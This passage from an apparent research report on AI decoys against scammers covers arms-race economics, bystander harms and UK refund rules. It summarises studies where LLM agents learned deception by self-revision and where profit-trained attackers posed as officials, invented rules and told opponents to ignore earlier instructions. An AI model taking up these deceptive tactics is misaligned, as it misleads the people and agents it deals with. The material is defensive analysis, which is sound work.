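| 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
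| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.75 | 1.6 |

In the paper's version, decoys become steadily harder to recognise. With truly equal numbers, they first become slightly easier and gain an advantage only near the end. This calculation omits how the two sides would change their strategies and how a decoy's choice of action affects its signals.

Even that late advantage depends on which change the program applies first. The paper defines mimicry and detection separately and doesn't explain how they combine. If detection came last, every decoy would produce a red signal at γ = 1, and mimicry would make no difference. But the disclosure rate at γ = 1 rose from 2.4% to 8.7% as mimicry went from 0 to 0.5, so mimicry must come last. This order means that decoys copy victims after scammers have found new ways to tell the two apart.

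In the opposite order, with both levels at 0.5, each signal would divide a decoy's odds by about 5 instead of 2, giving the scammer a large advantage. Which order is more realistic depends on which side can respond faster, and the model includes no data on that.

The mimicry and detection scales also measure different things. A mimicry level of 0.5 means that a decoy's signals are halfway to matching a victim's. Nobody knows how much money or work it would take to reach 0.5 on either scale, so equal levels may not represent equal effort. A useful comparison would give both sides the same budget and measure how much each can improve.

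The scammer's profit also changed unexpectedly, rising from 14.8 to 20.1 points when only the decoys' mimicry improved. The researchers attribute a similar rise in their "equal pace" results to longer conversations bringing the scammer more revenue per turn. But in this model, the scammer loses 5 points on each exchange with a decoy and only breaks even on each exchange with a victim. A likelier reason is that scammers who trust everyone quit less often, so they incur fewer of the 20-point penalties for quitting, and they lose nothing when a decoy captures an account. If scammers lost points for exposed accounts, better mimicry would probably reduce their profit.

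### How far real decoys are from a 55% share

A decoy share of 55% would mean that scammers have about 1.2 conversations with decoys for every one with a real person. No country appears to be close to this. Australia, which has one of the largest known deployments, provides a rough comparison.

Australians reported more than 494,000 scam incidents in 2024, according to Startup Daily. If people report one scam conversation in 20, which is only a guess, there were nearly 10 million scam conversations that year, and decoys would have needed to hold about 12 million. The phone company TPG had diverted nearly 590,000 calls to Apate's decoys by October 2026, according to EconoTimes. Even Apate's worldwide total of 2.5 million conversations is far below 12 million.

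TPG could divert many more calls to decoys. EFTM's *TPG Telecom launches AI powered CallShield to protect customers from scams* (2024) reports that the company's filter had blocked 19 million fraudulent calls, about 32 times as many as TPG has since sent to decoys. But blocking a call already protects the customer and costs less than a conversation.

A scammer is affected by the share of decoys among its own conversations, and a defender could raise that share in one place, so the national average may be the wrong thing to measure. Decoys also make up a larger share of phone conversations than of calls, because they always answer and real people often don't. Suppose a fifth of the numbers that a scammer dials belong to one phone company, which diverts 80% of the scam calls it carries. Decoys would receive 16% of the scammer's calls. If real people answer only one call in five, decoys would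 account for 49% of the answered calls.

That is close to the threshold, but an answered call isn't necessarily a conversation like those in the model. TPG's diverted calls lasted less than a minute on average, so many scammers must have hung up before even reaching the hook. The decoys' share of call time could be higher or lower, depending on how quickly real people hang up.

Defenders could also add decoys to the lists that callers buy. In *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026), researchers planted invented contact profiles and recorded 8,214 calls from 1,240 phone numbers. The profiles received an average of 281 calls each, and one received 1,676. But the study followed marketing, some of it legitimate, so decoys on such a list would also waste the time of honest salespeople. For decoys to make up 55% of a list with 10,000 real people,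 a defender would need to add more than 12,000 without the seller noticing.

Decoys can reach a high share of conversations much more easily when scammers wait for people to call them. Fulcrum describes Western Amber, an AI system by the YouTuber Kitboga and his team that phones known scam centres. One of its characters, Tony Sacramoni, is an elderly author trying to publish a book. He keeps interrupting the supposed publishing agent with odd requests, and the agent gives up after an hour. If a scam centre gets 40 calls a day from real people, 49 calls from characters like Tony would bring the decoy share to 55%.

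A single bank would find this harder. It could create decoy customers and spread their phone numbers, but it doesn't choose whom the scammers call. Scammers who pose as its staff could also start impersonating another bank as soon as the decoys became a nuisance.

The model can't represent such a move, because its scammers have only one pool of targets. They know the exact share of decoys in that pool, but they learn nothing in one conversation that helps them in the next, and they don't warn each other. Satyam and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers often share identities, equipment and knowledge.

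This simplification could make the model either overstate or understate how well decoys work. Scammers who pool what they know could recognise a decoy's name or phrasing immediately. But real scammers may underestimate how many decoys they face. If a centre's operators believe that 1% of callers are decoys when the true share is 55%, they start each call 99% confident that the caller is not a decoy. At the model's standard settings, it would take about seven signals from a decoy to lower that confidence to 50%, and the average simulated conversation is too short to provide that many. A sudden local increase in decoys could therefore do scammers a lot of harm until they notice it.

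All of this assumes that each conversation with a decoy uses up something the scammer needs. In Marketplace's *How AI chatbots are turning the tables on scammers*, an interviewer asked Apate's founder, Dali Kaafar, whether his company had found any scam agents talking to its decoys. Kaafar spoke of this as something that might happen and said he would love it, because bots that are busy talking to bots don't scam people. His reasoning would hold for a scammer with a fixed number of phone lines, but not for a scam agent that can cheaply open another conversation.

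## How the two sides adapt and escalate

If decoys start to cost scammers money, scammers will change how they work, and defenders will have to respond. Satyam and colleagues modelled this arms race by adjusting the levels of mimicry and detection by hand. Other researchers have let language models play both sides of a contest, and in some of these experiments an agent changed its tactics in response to its results. All of the experiments are simulations, and only one is about scams.

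### Language models as scammer and victim

In *Bot Wars Evolved*, Basta, Atkins and Kaafar (2025) had language models write 3,200 scam conversations. Mixtral and DeepSeek played the scammer, and Mixtral, DeepSeek, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the victim. Each of the eight pairings produced 100 conversations for each of four scams: fake technical support, a fake refund, a fake reward, and a false alarm about the victim's Social Security number.

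The scammer's goal was to collect as much personal information as possible, and the victim's was to prolong the conversation while giving little away. Before each reply, the model reasoned through a set of tactics. A technical-support scammer would establish a problem, propose a fix and then press for payment, while the victim could act confused, ask for clarification or make an excuse. Conversations could last at most 50 turns.

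The researchers compared the results with 338 transcripts of people baiting real scammers on YouTube, which totalled 179 hours and averaged about 32 minutes each. GPT-4 graded the simulated replies from 1 to 3 for coherence, engagement and naturalness. The victims scored 2.84 to 3.0 for naturalness, but the scammers scored only 1.23 to 2.29, partly because they needed contrived reasons to ask for personal details. GPT-4 gave its own replies the best marks overall, though it may have favoured writing in its own style. DeepSeek sustained conversations best according to the abstract, but GPT-4 did according to the results section.

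Some of the simulated conversations closely resembled the real ones. In the Social Security scam, human baiters faced an average of 2.7 requests for personal information and gave 2.2 pieces. When DeepSeek played the scammer, GPT-4 faced 3.1 requests and gave 2.4 pieces. GPT-3.5 gave almost nothing in any scam. However, the reported percentages suggest that this comparison used only 6 to 23 of the 100 simulated conversations for each pairing and scam.

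Even if the simulated conversations matched the YouTube transcripts perfectly, they wouldn't show which side would win. GPT-4 kept the scammer interested by supplying false details, and getting those details counted as success for the scammer. A scammer could collect all the information it wanted, all of it false, while the victim kept talking for 50 turns, and both would have done what the researchers asked. Neither side had to work out whether the other was genuine, and the scammer had no bank account to lose and no other targets waiting. The YouTube transcripts also favor successful decoys, since people who bait scammers for an audience have a reason to publish their best calls.

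### What agents learn from losing

The models in *Bot Wars Evolved* didn't learn from one conversation to the next. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that did learn this way as they competed for business contracts. Two agents pitched to a client played by GPT-4o. Each agent had information about its own real skills, costs and deadlines, but the client had only the pitches. A GPT-4o auditor with access to the facts counted the false claims.

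After a session, the agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers tested six models in 50 scenarios. The table shows the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Contracts won | Turns with a deceptive claim | Deceptive claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% | 3.5 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% | 3.6 → 3.7 |
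| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% | 3.3 → 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% | 3.1 → 3.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% | 3.5 → 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% | 3.0 → 3.4 |

Before the revision, each model already lied in at least 84% of its sessions. Afterwards, the agents spread their lies over more of the conversation. The number of deceptive claims rose by only 3% to 16% while the number of wins rose at least fourfold, so the agents must have improved something besides the quantity of their lies. Their lies may have become more believable or their pitches more persuasive, but the study doesn't separate the two.

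Ying and colleagues also steered some agents towards honesty during the revision. These agents could still win, and Gemini won every time. Despite their instructions to be honest, the Gemini and Kimi versions made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised their instructions without guidance. The researchers interpret this number as rhetorical effort, although they define it as a count of deceptive claims.

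The paper's main conclusion is that deceptive tactics work in new situations while honest ones often don't, but the evidence for this is weak. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won all nine with deceptive tactics and about six with supposedly honest ones. If each scenario was a single contest, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The paper also calls deception "evolutionarily stable", meaning that no other strategy could displace it, but the agents revised their instructions only once, so the experiment can't show where repeated revisions would lead.

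The study is more informative about legitimate agents, since scam agents are already dishonest. If a customer's assistant phones businesses that use screening agents and revises its script based on which calls get through, it might learn to describe every call as urgent. Screening agents would then have reason to ignore claims of urgency, including true ones from hospitals. Nobody has reported this happening, but it could happen without anyone telling the assistant to lie.

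### Attackers that keep whatever pays

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, trained attackers using only their earnings as feedback, without a list of tricks or anyone judging what they wrote. Each attacker was GPT-5.2 with a set of written instructions. A program varied the instructions, tried the variations against a fixed opponent, kept the four most profitable and repeated the process five times.

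In one of the four games, two players had to agree on how to divide 100 points. Each player's gain was their share minus 30, so an even split gave both a gain of 20. If they couldn't agree, both got zero. The table shows the average gains over 20 games against each opponent.

| Opponent | Attacker's gain before training | Attacker's gain after training | Opponent's gain after training |
|---|---|---|---|
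| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

A gain of 65 means that the attacker took 95 of the 100 points, and its opponent accepted the other five when it could have refused and lost nothing. GPT-5.2 seems to have limited the attacker's gain the most, but it lost about 20 points on average when it accepted a deal. The two players' gains add up to 40 when they agree and zero when they don't. For GPT-5.2 they add up to an average of 26, so it must have accepted a deal in 13 of the 20 games. The other five models accepted a deal every time.

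The attackers learned to pose as officials or test supervisors, invent rules and penalties, set false deadlines, and claim that a technical quirk had reversed the numbers. They also used ordinary bargaining tactics, such as opening with an extreme offer. Wang and colleagues stress that the attackers relied mainly on negotiation, not on the usual tricks for hijacking a language model. That distinction is hard to maintain, because in many of their examples the attacker tells the opponent to ignore its earlier instructions.

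The results should concern banks. Pai and Xian wrote the attacks in FraudBench by hand, so an agent that does well against them could still do badly against an attacker that has searched for attacks that work on that agent.

The researchers also used the same transcripts to improve the defence. They gave each opponent a selection of its worst games, had it summarise its mistakes as a few rules, and added those rules to its instructions. All six models then made a profit against the same attackers as before, averaging 1.6 to 9.3 points. When the researchers trained new attackers against the improved opponents, the defence mostly held, but in a minority of cases it needed further rounds. They describe this evidence as preliminary and give no numbers for it.

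A scam operation could use the same method with payments as its score, but it would learn much more slowly. In the game, every attempt produced a result within ten turns. If only 1% of targets pay, an operation would need about 2,300 conversations per script to have a good chance of detecting one that doubled the rate to 2%. Testing 60 scripts, the most this search could try, would take about 140,000 conversations, or $14,000 at ten cents each. A large criminal business could afford that, but a small one might not have enough targets.

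Decoy operators get more feedback from each conversation than scammers do. If about 18% of decoy conversations yield an account, as in the email study by Siadati and colleagues, an operator would need about 95 conversations with each version of a script to recognise that one doubled the rate. Scammers could learn faster by measuring an earlier step, such as whether the target agrees to move to another app, but they would risk choosing scripts that start friendships without making much money.

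### Using up the other side's capacity

Hostile agents can also do damage without gaining anything themselves. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods but benefited only from the other two, so it had to trade. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing.

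The researchers tested several protections, and a neutral mediator worked best. When both traders handed it a deal, it carried out the exchange and neither could cheat. They then added hostile agents in stages, until 16 of the 34 agents were hostile, and measured how much the honest ones gained over 200 rounds.

When hostile agents simply cheated, honest agents averaged 1,556 points each. The most effective attack reduced this to 1,350, a loss that Ng and Shen put at 13.3%. In this attack, the hostile agents made 766 bait offers designed to waste honest agents' goods and fill their limited working memory. They also sent 1,099 private messages that mentioned a real trade and added a claim nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else.

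The 13.3% therefore doesn't measure wasted capacity alone. Every version of the attack that used bait offers also used divisive messages. An earlier version that relied on divisive messages reduced the honest agents' gains by 2.4%, so the bait may have mattered, but the messages also changed between versions. The researchers ran each version only once, and their first and crudest attack raised the honest agents' gains by 14%, so some of the 13.3% may be due to chance.

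The market recovered within 10 to 20 rounds each time more hostile agents arrived. Honest agents learned to avoid the newcomers, and the mediator still guaranteed the deals that both sides submitted to it. An online marketplace could do something similar by holding a buyer's money until the goods arrive. The fake seller of free patio furniture would then earn nothing, however convincing the messages were. But this protects buyers only while they pay through the marketplace, so the scammer would next try to persuade them to pay elsewhere.

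### The sequence of countermoves

Field reports and simulations together suggest a rough sequence, although the steps can overlap.

| Step | What the two sides do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Phone companies block suspicious numbers, and scammers display different ones | Observed in the field |
| Engaging | Decoys keep scammers talking, and some scammers hang up | Observed in the field |
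| Testing for machines | Scammers ask whether a target is real; screening agents question callers | Occasional questions from scammers observed in the field; detailed questioning of callers tested with volunteers; systematic tests by scam agents only predicted |
| Better imitation | Decoys keep human hours; scam workers use face-swapping software | Observed in the field; a continuing race between automated sides only simulated |
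| Tests only a human can pass | One side demands live video or some other proof | Demands for video observed in the field; a test that keeps working only predicted |
| Shared blacklists | Banks share scammers' accounts and numbers; scammers share lists of decoys | Observed in the field among defenders; only predicted for networks of scam agents |

Scammers have tested for decoys rather casually so far, with a direct question here and a code word there. The costs of testing may explain this. A test also drives away some real targets, who lose patience or don't want to appear on camera. It pays for itself only if

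*f* ρ *dM* > *l* (1 − ρ) *qV*

where *f* is the share of decoys that fail and *l* is the share of real targets the test drives away. As in the earlier break-even formula, ρ is the decoy share, *dM* is the average cost of the accounts that a decoy exposes, and *qV* is the average income from a real target. The inequality leaves out the small savings from ending conversations early.

With the earlier illustrative figures, *dM* is $40 and *qV* is $20. If the test catches 80% of decoys and loses 20% of real targets, testing pays once decoys make up more than about 11% of the scammer's conversations. If decoys only waste a scam agent's time, at ten cents a conversation, that threshold rises to about 98%. Scammers would therefore have little reason to test systematically while decoys are rare, and decoys that get accounts closed are the most likely to provoke an arms race.

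A scammer can ask for a live video call as an obvious test of whether a target is human. Chatterbox could only respond to such requests with excuses. Scam workers already get the same request from their victims, and they handle it by having a person take the call using face-swapping software. A decoy operator could similarly keep one person on hand to take short video calls for hundreds of decoys. Both sides would then consist mostly of software, with people available for video calls. A successful call would not show the scammer that a person was writing the decoy's messages.

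Screening agents and banks also deal with legitimate machines, so they need proof of who a caller represents more than proof that it is human. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists standards for identifying agents among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

Blacklists work only if the people who receive them can act on them. In the simulated market, honest agents earned a total of 1,105 points when everyone's reputation score was shown, fewer than the 1,209 they earned with no protection. The total rose to 1,352 when agents could also cut ties with cheats and find new partners. These were single runs, but the pattern makes sense. A bank can freeze a mule account once it learns of it, but by the time a phone owner learns that a number is suspicious, the scammer may have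 stopped using it.

If scammers avoid every number on their lists of decoys, real people would be safer with their own numbers on those lists too. An anti-spam company once built its business on this idea.

### How spammers closed down Blue Security

Blue Security, an Israeli company, offered its users a program called Blue Frog. When a user reported a spam email, the program automatically sent a complaint to the website the email advertised, asking it to take the company's users off its mailing list. Each user's program sent only one complaint per spam email, but the same email had usually gone to many users. Schneier on Security's *Spammers Win One* (2006) quotes a news report that the company had 522,000 customers, and that the flood of requests disrupted spammers' work so badly that a handful complied.

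Spammers who wanted the complaints to stop could use the company's free tool, which compared their mailing lists with an encrypted list of Blue Frog users and removed any matches. The company's chief executive, Eran Reshef, said the world's top two spammers had already done this, according to a Tech Monitor report from the time.

Another spammer instead used the tool to identify every Blue Frog user on the list, by comparing the list before and after cleaning. He then wrote to them, threatening 20 to 40 times as much spam unless they left the service within 48 hours.

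Traffic from tens of thousands of hijacked computers then flooded Blue Security's website, an attack Reshef blamed on the same spammer. On 2 May 2006, the company redirected visitors to its blog on TypePad, a Six Apart service, and the flood of traffic followed. Evers (2006) reported that about 10 million blogs on TypePad and its sister service LiveJournal were offline or barely reachable for several hours. The attackers also hit Tucows, which managed Blue Security's web address. CRN's *Blue Security Gives Up, Spammer Wins* reports that Tucows was also down for several hours, affecting thousands of its customers.

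Reshef denied passing the attack on to TypePad and compared the criticism to blaming the victim of a crime. John Levine, who chaired an anti-spam research group, disagreed. In a news report that Information Security News circulated, he said a company that knows it is under attack shouldn't point its web address at somebody else. Levine had objected to Blue Security's plan from the start. In *Abusive Anti-Anti-Spam Scheme a Dreadful Strategy*, he called it vigilantism and said deliberate attacks on websites are illegal. The company maintained that its service was legal.

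The company gave up two weeks after the attack on TypePad. Reshef told Singel (2006), in *Under Attack, Spam Fighter Folds*, that he didn't want to be responsible for a growing war that could bring down internet providers and websites around the world. "Our users never signed up for this kind of thing," he said in another interview, quoted in Slashdot's *Blue Security Gives up the Fight*. Within hours of its giving up, further attacks had knocked the company's farewell message and thousands more websites offline, according to Krebs (2006), in *Blue Security Kicked While It's Down*.

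### Could decoys provoke the same response?

Companies that run decoys are less likely to face retaliation than Blue Security, which announced what it was doing. Decoys work by concealment, so a scammer who loses an account after talking to one may not know which conversation exposed it, let alone who ran the decoy. A large phone company or bank is also harder to knock offline than a start-up. These protections are weakest for the small companies that run decoys for many clients and publicise their results.

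The cleaning tool is a more worrying precedent. Its output revealed the addresses of Blue Security's users to anyone who already had a large enough list, although the company didn't hand the addresses over. Defenders could make the same mistake by offering a service that checks whether a number belongs to a decoy, even if they meant it only for banks and the police. A scammer with access could submit thousands of numbers and record which ones belong to decoys. If decoys had a recognisable style, scammers could identify them without such a service.

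A scammer could retaliate by filling a bank's phone lines or a decoy operator's accounts with automated chats, much as the hostile agents in the simulated market filled the honest agents' memory with bait offers. But at ordinary prices, each conversation would cost the scammer about as much as it cost the defender. Sending web traffic from hijacked computers, the method used in 2006, costs almost nothing, so a scammer who wanted revenge would still have good reason to prefer it. The defenders' rented phone and cloud services would be exposed to such an attack.

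Blue Security's plan also depended on every major spammer preferring to comply. The company reportedly persuaded the top two, but one who refused was enough to close it. This single closure shows that retaliation can work, but not how often scammers would attempt it. Levine said that spammers had also attacked other anti-spam projects.

### When scammers move elsewhere

For most scammers, finding other victims is easier than fighting back. This displacement can look like success to the defender who causes it. Scam calls on one phone network may decrease because scammers have given up, or because they are calling another network's customers, sending messages instead, or targeting another country.

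With the same illustrative costs, a scam agent earns $19.90 per conversation when there are no decoys. If 30% of its conversations are with decoys that expose accounts, it earns $1.90. The break-even formula predicts that the scam will continue because it is still profitable, but a scammer who can reach an unprotected group at little extra cost would earn about ten times as much by moving. Even a decoy share of 10% would cut profits to $13.90. Scammers should therefore start to leave a well-defended network long before decoys make scamming unprofitable.

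An older case from the spam business shows that a local success can be temporary. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a company that hosted spammers' equipment. Estimates of the resulting worldwide drop in spam ranged from 50% to 75%, according to *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* (Hines, 2009). By the following February, Hines wrote that such action works, but not for long. The spammers had moved their equipment, though the drop spared people a great deal of spam in the meantime.

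Basta and colleagues argue that blocking calls only sends scammers to new targets, and they present decoys as an alternative. They don't measure this displacement, and decoys could cause it too. But a blocked scammer knows immediately that the call has failed, while a scammer talking to a decoy may not find out for weeks, so decoys could delay displacement for as long as they remain convincing.

Measuring how much scam harm moves to other banks would require data from outside the protected network. If a bank's scam losses fall by $10 million while losses at similar banks rise by $8 million more than expected, most of the harm has probably moved. Commonwealth Bank's figures cover only its own customers, so they would show the same fall whether or not the harm had moved.

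### When neither machine hangs up

In escalation, both sides spend more to improve, while in displacement the contest moves elsewhere. In a stalemate, both sides stay and carry on without improving. The scam agent keeps trying to win the target's trust, the decoy keeps trying to get an account number, and both owners pay for the conversation.

Some existing designs would make this likely. If Puppeteer, the decoy system by Charnsethikul and colleagues, can't get any information, it chats until the scammer leaves. A human scammer will eventually leave, but a scam agent might have no reason to, because another reply costs about one cent at commercial prices. If a victim is worth $2,000, replying makes sense as long as it adds more than 1 in 200,000 to the chance of a payment. An agent that followed this rule could keep replying even if it was almost certain that it was talking to a decoy.

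Nobody has documented a long stalemate in the field. The simulations usually limit the number of turns, so they can't show how long two agents would continue without a limit. The very short calls to Apate's decoys suggest that most phone scammers, human or automated, give up quickly.

A stalemate between text agents would cost very little, but one between voice agents would cost more. At $3 to $7 an hour, two rented voice agents left talking for a weekend would cost each owner about $150 to $340 and occupy a phone line at each end. Unless the scammer is short of lines, only the companies selling the calls and the models would gain.

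Ending the conversation after a set number of turns with nothing new could prevent most of this waste, but the number is hard to choose. The Chatterbox conversations that produced a payment address typically took 70 messages or more, so a decoy that gave up after 50 would save a few cents and miss most of the addresses it was meant to find. A scammer who knew the limit could also stall until the decoy quit.

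A defender can't detect a stalemate by measuring wasted time, because it rises whether a decoy is wearing out a human scammer or talking to another machine. The defender would also have to check whether longer conversations still reveal new scammer accounts. If the time keeps rising but the number of new accounts doesn't, the defender is probably paying for conversations with software, or with scammers who have learned not to reveal their accounts.

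## Harm to bystanders and the rules that assign responsibility

Scammers and automated defenders also affect people who never chose to take part in their contest. A decoy can waste the time of a worker whom a scam compound punishes for low earnings, or report a bank account whose owner doesn't know criminals are using it. Laws on refunds, automated voices and recording help determine who pays for such harm and who has a reason to automate.

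### Workers who miss their targets

ICAT's *Forced into Crime* (2026), a statement by international anti-trafficking agencies, estimates that hundreds of thousands of trafficked people are behind scam messages. INTERPOL points out that not everyone who commits fraud in a scam centre is a trafficking victim. A decoy's operator can rarely tell from the messages whether a prisoner or a willing criminal wrote them.

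Compounds punish workers who bring in too little money. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) interviewed 19 survivors for *A Wicked Problem* (2026), and all of them described suffering or witnessing mistreatment that the office considers torture. A Sri Lankan survivor said that managers put people who missed their monthly targets in containers of water for hours. A Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day or face fines, beatings or sale to a harsher compound. The insiders in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* described similar threats, along with inflated charges that kept workers in debt, including one worker's bill for "breathing seaside air".

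A scam worker who spends time on a decoy gets no closer to an earnings target. There is good evidence that decoys use up scammers' time and that managers punish low earnings, but nobody has documented a punishment that resulted from a decoy.

The risk to workers depends on what the managers measure. If managers set a fixed target in dollars, decoys would push more workers below it. OHCHR also describes morning assemblies where managers tortured low-performing teams in front of the others. If managers always pick the worst team, decoys would affect which team they pick more than how many people they hurt. Some software made for scam compounds sets a quota of people to contact. A friendly decoy would help a worker meet that quota, at least until the managers noticed that no money was arriving.

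Decoys might still help trafficked people overall, because a syndicate that earns less from each worker has less reason to recruit and guard more. OHCHR reports that operators quickly replaced workers whom police released in raids. If raids fail because the business stays profitable, reducing the profit could work better.

But that benefit would take time, and managers can respond sooner by raising targets or selling workers to other operations. It would also take many decoys. OHCHR cites an estimate of at least 300,000 people in the scam workforce, while the decoy agent Chatterbox talked to 568 accounts in seven weeks. A project of that size can make one worker miss a day's target, but it can't make the industry less profitable, so its benefits have to come from the accounts it exposes and what researchers learn.

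Spokoyny and colleagues, who built Chatterbox, acknowledge that most of the people running pig butchering scams appear to be forced labourers. They nevertheless conclude in their ethics section that the work shouldn't cause the scammers any tangible injury, because they deliberately didn't identify them. They overlook the risk that a worker who wastes a month of messages will miss a quota and be beaten, even if nobody is identified.

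To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to know which compounds' workers encountered many decoys, and when. They could then compare survivors' accounts of targets and punishments in those compounds with accounts from similar compounds where workers encountered few decoys. Recruitment figures would help, as would the prices traffickers charge for workers, since OHCHR found that people were bought and sold through online marketplaces. If decoys reduced both prices and recruitment without increasing punishments, they would probably be helping. Researchers could start more simply by asking survivors whether managers ever blamed them for talking to a decoy.

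### If software replaces the workers

Stalling a fully automated scam agent is safer than stalling a human scammer, because no worker risks being beaten for missing a quota. Automation could also reduce the demand for trafficked workers. In The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), Neal Jetton, who leads Interpol's cybercrime directorate, says he hasn't yet seen AI reduce trafficking into South-East Asia but expects scam centres to need fewer low-level workers over time.

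Available reports suggest that, for now, more people are being lured into working in scam centers. In July 2026 Amy Pope, who heads the UN's migration agency, described a growing number of such cases, with victims from more than 80 countries, according to PBS's *Criminal gangs increasingly lure victims to work in online scam centers*. Better detection may account for some of the increase. Criminals also use AI to find recruits. OHCHR describes evidence that they automatically search social media for people with money or job problems, then target them with false offers.

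Traffickers might find other uses for the people they control. Ang (2025), in *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes*, quotes the Interpol analyst Stephanie Baroud, who expects AI to change trafficking without ending it. Ling Li, who co-wrote *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, warns in the same article that governments may lose interest in scam centres once fewer of their own citizens are at risk of being trafficked.

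People already inside the compounds face a different danger. A manager who no longer needs a worker might let them go, but might also sell them or demand a ransom from their family. OHCHR found that compounds were already selling workers and demanding ransoms, with reported demands as high as $100,000. These practices are a reason for concern about automation, but its effect is unknown because nobody has compared what happens to workers in compounds that automate with what happens to workers in those that don't.

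### People who reach a decoy by mistake

Many scams open with a message that looks like an honest wrong number. Someone who mistypes a friend's number and reaches a decoy could therefore end up in a friendly conversation with software. Spokoyny and colleagues expected such mistakes to be rare. Their system, Chatterbox, never wrote first, and it stopped when the other person stopped replying. If a chat didn't clearly look like a scam, the researchers ended it and never contacted that person again.

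Hijacked accounts create a similar problem for decoys that send the first message. Siadati and colleagues were confident that the addresses in their study belonged to scammers, but a spam trap, one of their sources, records only where a message came from. Criminals also send messages from hijacked accounts, so a decoy that writes to such an account could reach its real owner.

If a scammer spoofs someone's phone number and a company treats that number as suspicious, the company may divert the real owner's calls to a decoy. A decoy that calls the spoofed number may also reach the owner, who has nothing to do with the scam.

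Most honest callers who reach a decoy would lose only a few minutes. The harm is greater if the caller needs help urgently, or if the decoy's operator reports the number and other companies start blocking it. GSMA's accuracy figure for the calls that TPG diverts is too vague to show how often honest callers reach a decoy.

### The owners of reported accounts

When a decoy captures the details of a mule account, a bank may freeze or close the account. This can protect future victims, but it can also punish an account holder who is a victim too. OHCHR interviewed survivors of scam compounds who had been forced to open bank accounts or hand over existing ones. One Thai survivor faced criminal charges over payments through her accounts even after her rescue. Experts told OHCHR that banks may permanently refuse to serve people in this position.

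OHCHR doesn't link these cases to decoys, but a decoy's report could start the same process. The bank would learn that a criminal gave out the account number. This is strong evidence that criminals are using the account, but only weak evidence that the owner is one of them.

A scammer who suspects a decoy could give it an account number unrelated to the scam, such as a rival's or a stranger's, so that the bank acts against that account holder. No published study documents this tactic, but successful decoys would make it more attractive. A bank can guard against it by checking the account for unusual incoming payments before acting on a report.

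Waiting could also harm others, since another victim could pay into the account. A bank could hold suspicious incoming payments while letting the owner pay rent and buy food. It could ask where the money came from before deciding whether to close the account.

### Recorded conversations

A decoy's records can contain information about people who aren't scammers. In Chatterbox's conversations, scammers sent photos, video or audio 22% of the time, and 48% of the images were selfies. The person in a selfie may be a stranger whose photos the scammer copied. Chatterbox's written descriptions of these images covered what people looked like, so the transcript could record a stranger's appearance in both image and text.

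Spokoyny and colleagues removed names and phone numbers from their transcripts. This partly protects an honest person who wrote by mistake, though a face or a detailed life story can still identify someone.

Phone decoys may record more sensitive information. A patient who thinks a clinic has answered might give their name, date of birth and medical problem before noticing anything odd. The complete records that make diverted calls useful to phone companies would include all of this. The operator can limit the harm by deleting recordings of wrongly diverted calls and sharing only account numbers and scam scripts with banks.

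### Suspicion of real people

Scammers who worry about decoys also become suspicious of real victims. Spokoyny and colleagues found that most scam conversations included questions to test whether the target was genuine. A real person benefits if the scammer drops them after such a test. But if the scammer demands a live video or a photo of a passport, they can use what a real victim sends for blackmail or identity theft.

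A small payment would be an even better test, since decoys don't pay. If decoys became common, scammers might ask for a little money early, and people who passed the test would lose that money, though this is still a prediction.

People may also stop trusting genuine calls. The listeners in the study by Bhatti and colleagues often took real voices for artificial ones, and someone who makes the same mistake might hang up on a bank's real fraud team. Scams are probably the main cause of this distrust, but decoys and screening agents add to it by making conversations with software more common. Nobody has measured how much they add. Honest callers who fail screening and customers whom banks wrongly flag are harmed more directly.

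### UK refunds for scam payments

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment companies have had to refund most people whom scammers trick into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the bank may deduct up to £100. It can refuse to pay if the customer was too careless, but banks seldom do. They rejected about 1,700 claims, or 2%, for this reason in the first quarter of 2026, according to data from the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026).

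Splitting the cost gave receiving banks a new reason to look for mule accounts. If an account would have received £10,000 from victims who qualify for refunds, closing it in time saves the receiving bank £5,000 and the victims' banks the same amount. Information from decoys is therefore worth money to both sides. The rule also encourages banks to automate their checks. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that 12 of 23 payment companies had used outside suppliers since 2023 to fight these scams, mainly by profiling customers and payments.

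Frontier Economics compared scams in the rule's first year with those in 2023. The average monthly value of scam payments fell by about 21%, equivalent to £73 million a year. Banks refunded 65% of the losses, up from 54%. Customers gained about £39 million a year from the higher refund rate and another £34 million because they avoided losses that banks wouldn't have refunded before. Because there was less fraud, the banks paid about the same total in refunds, but they spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. That leaves an overall benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

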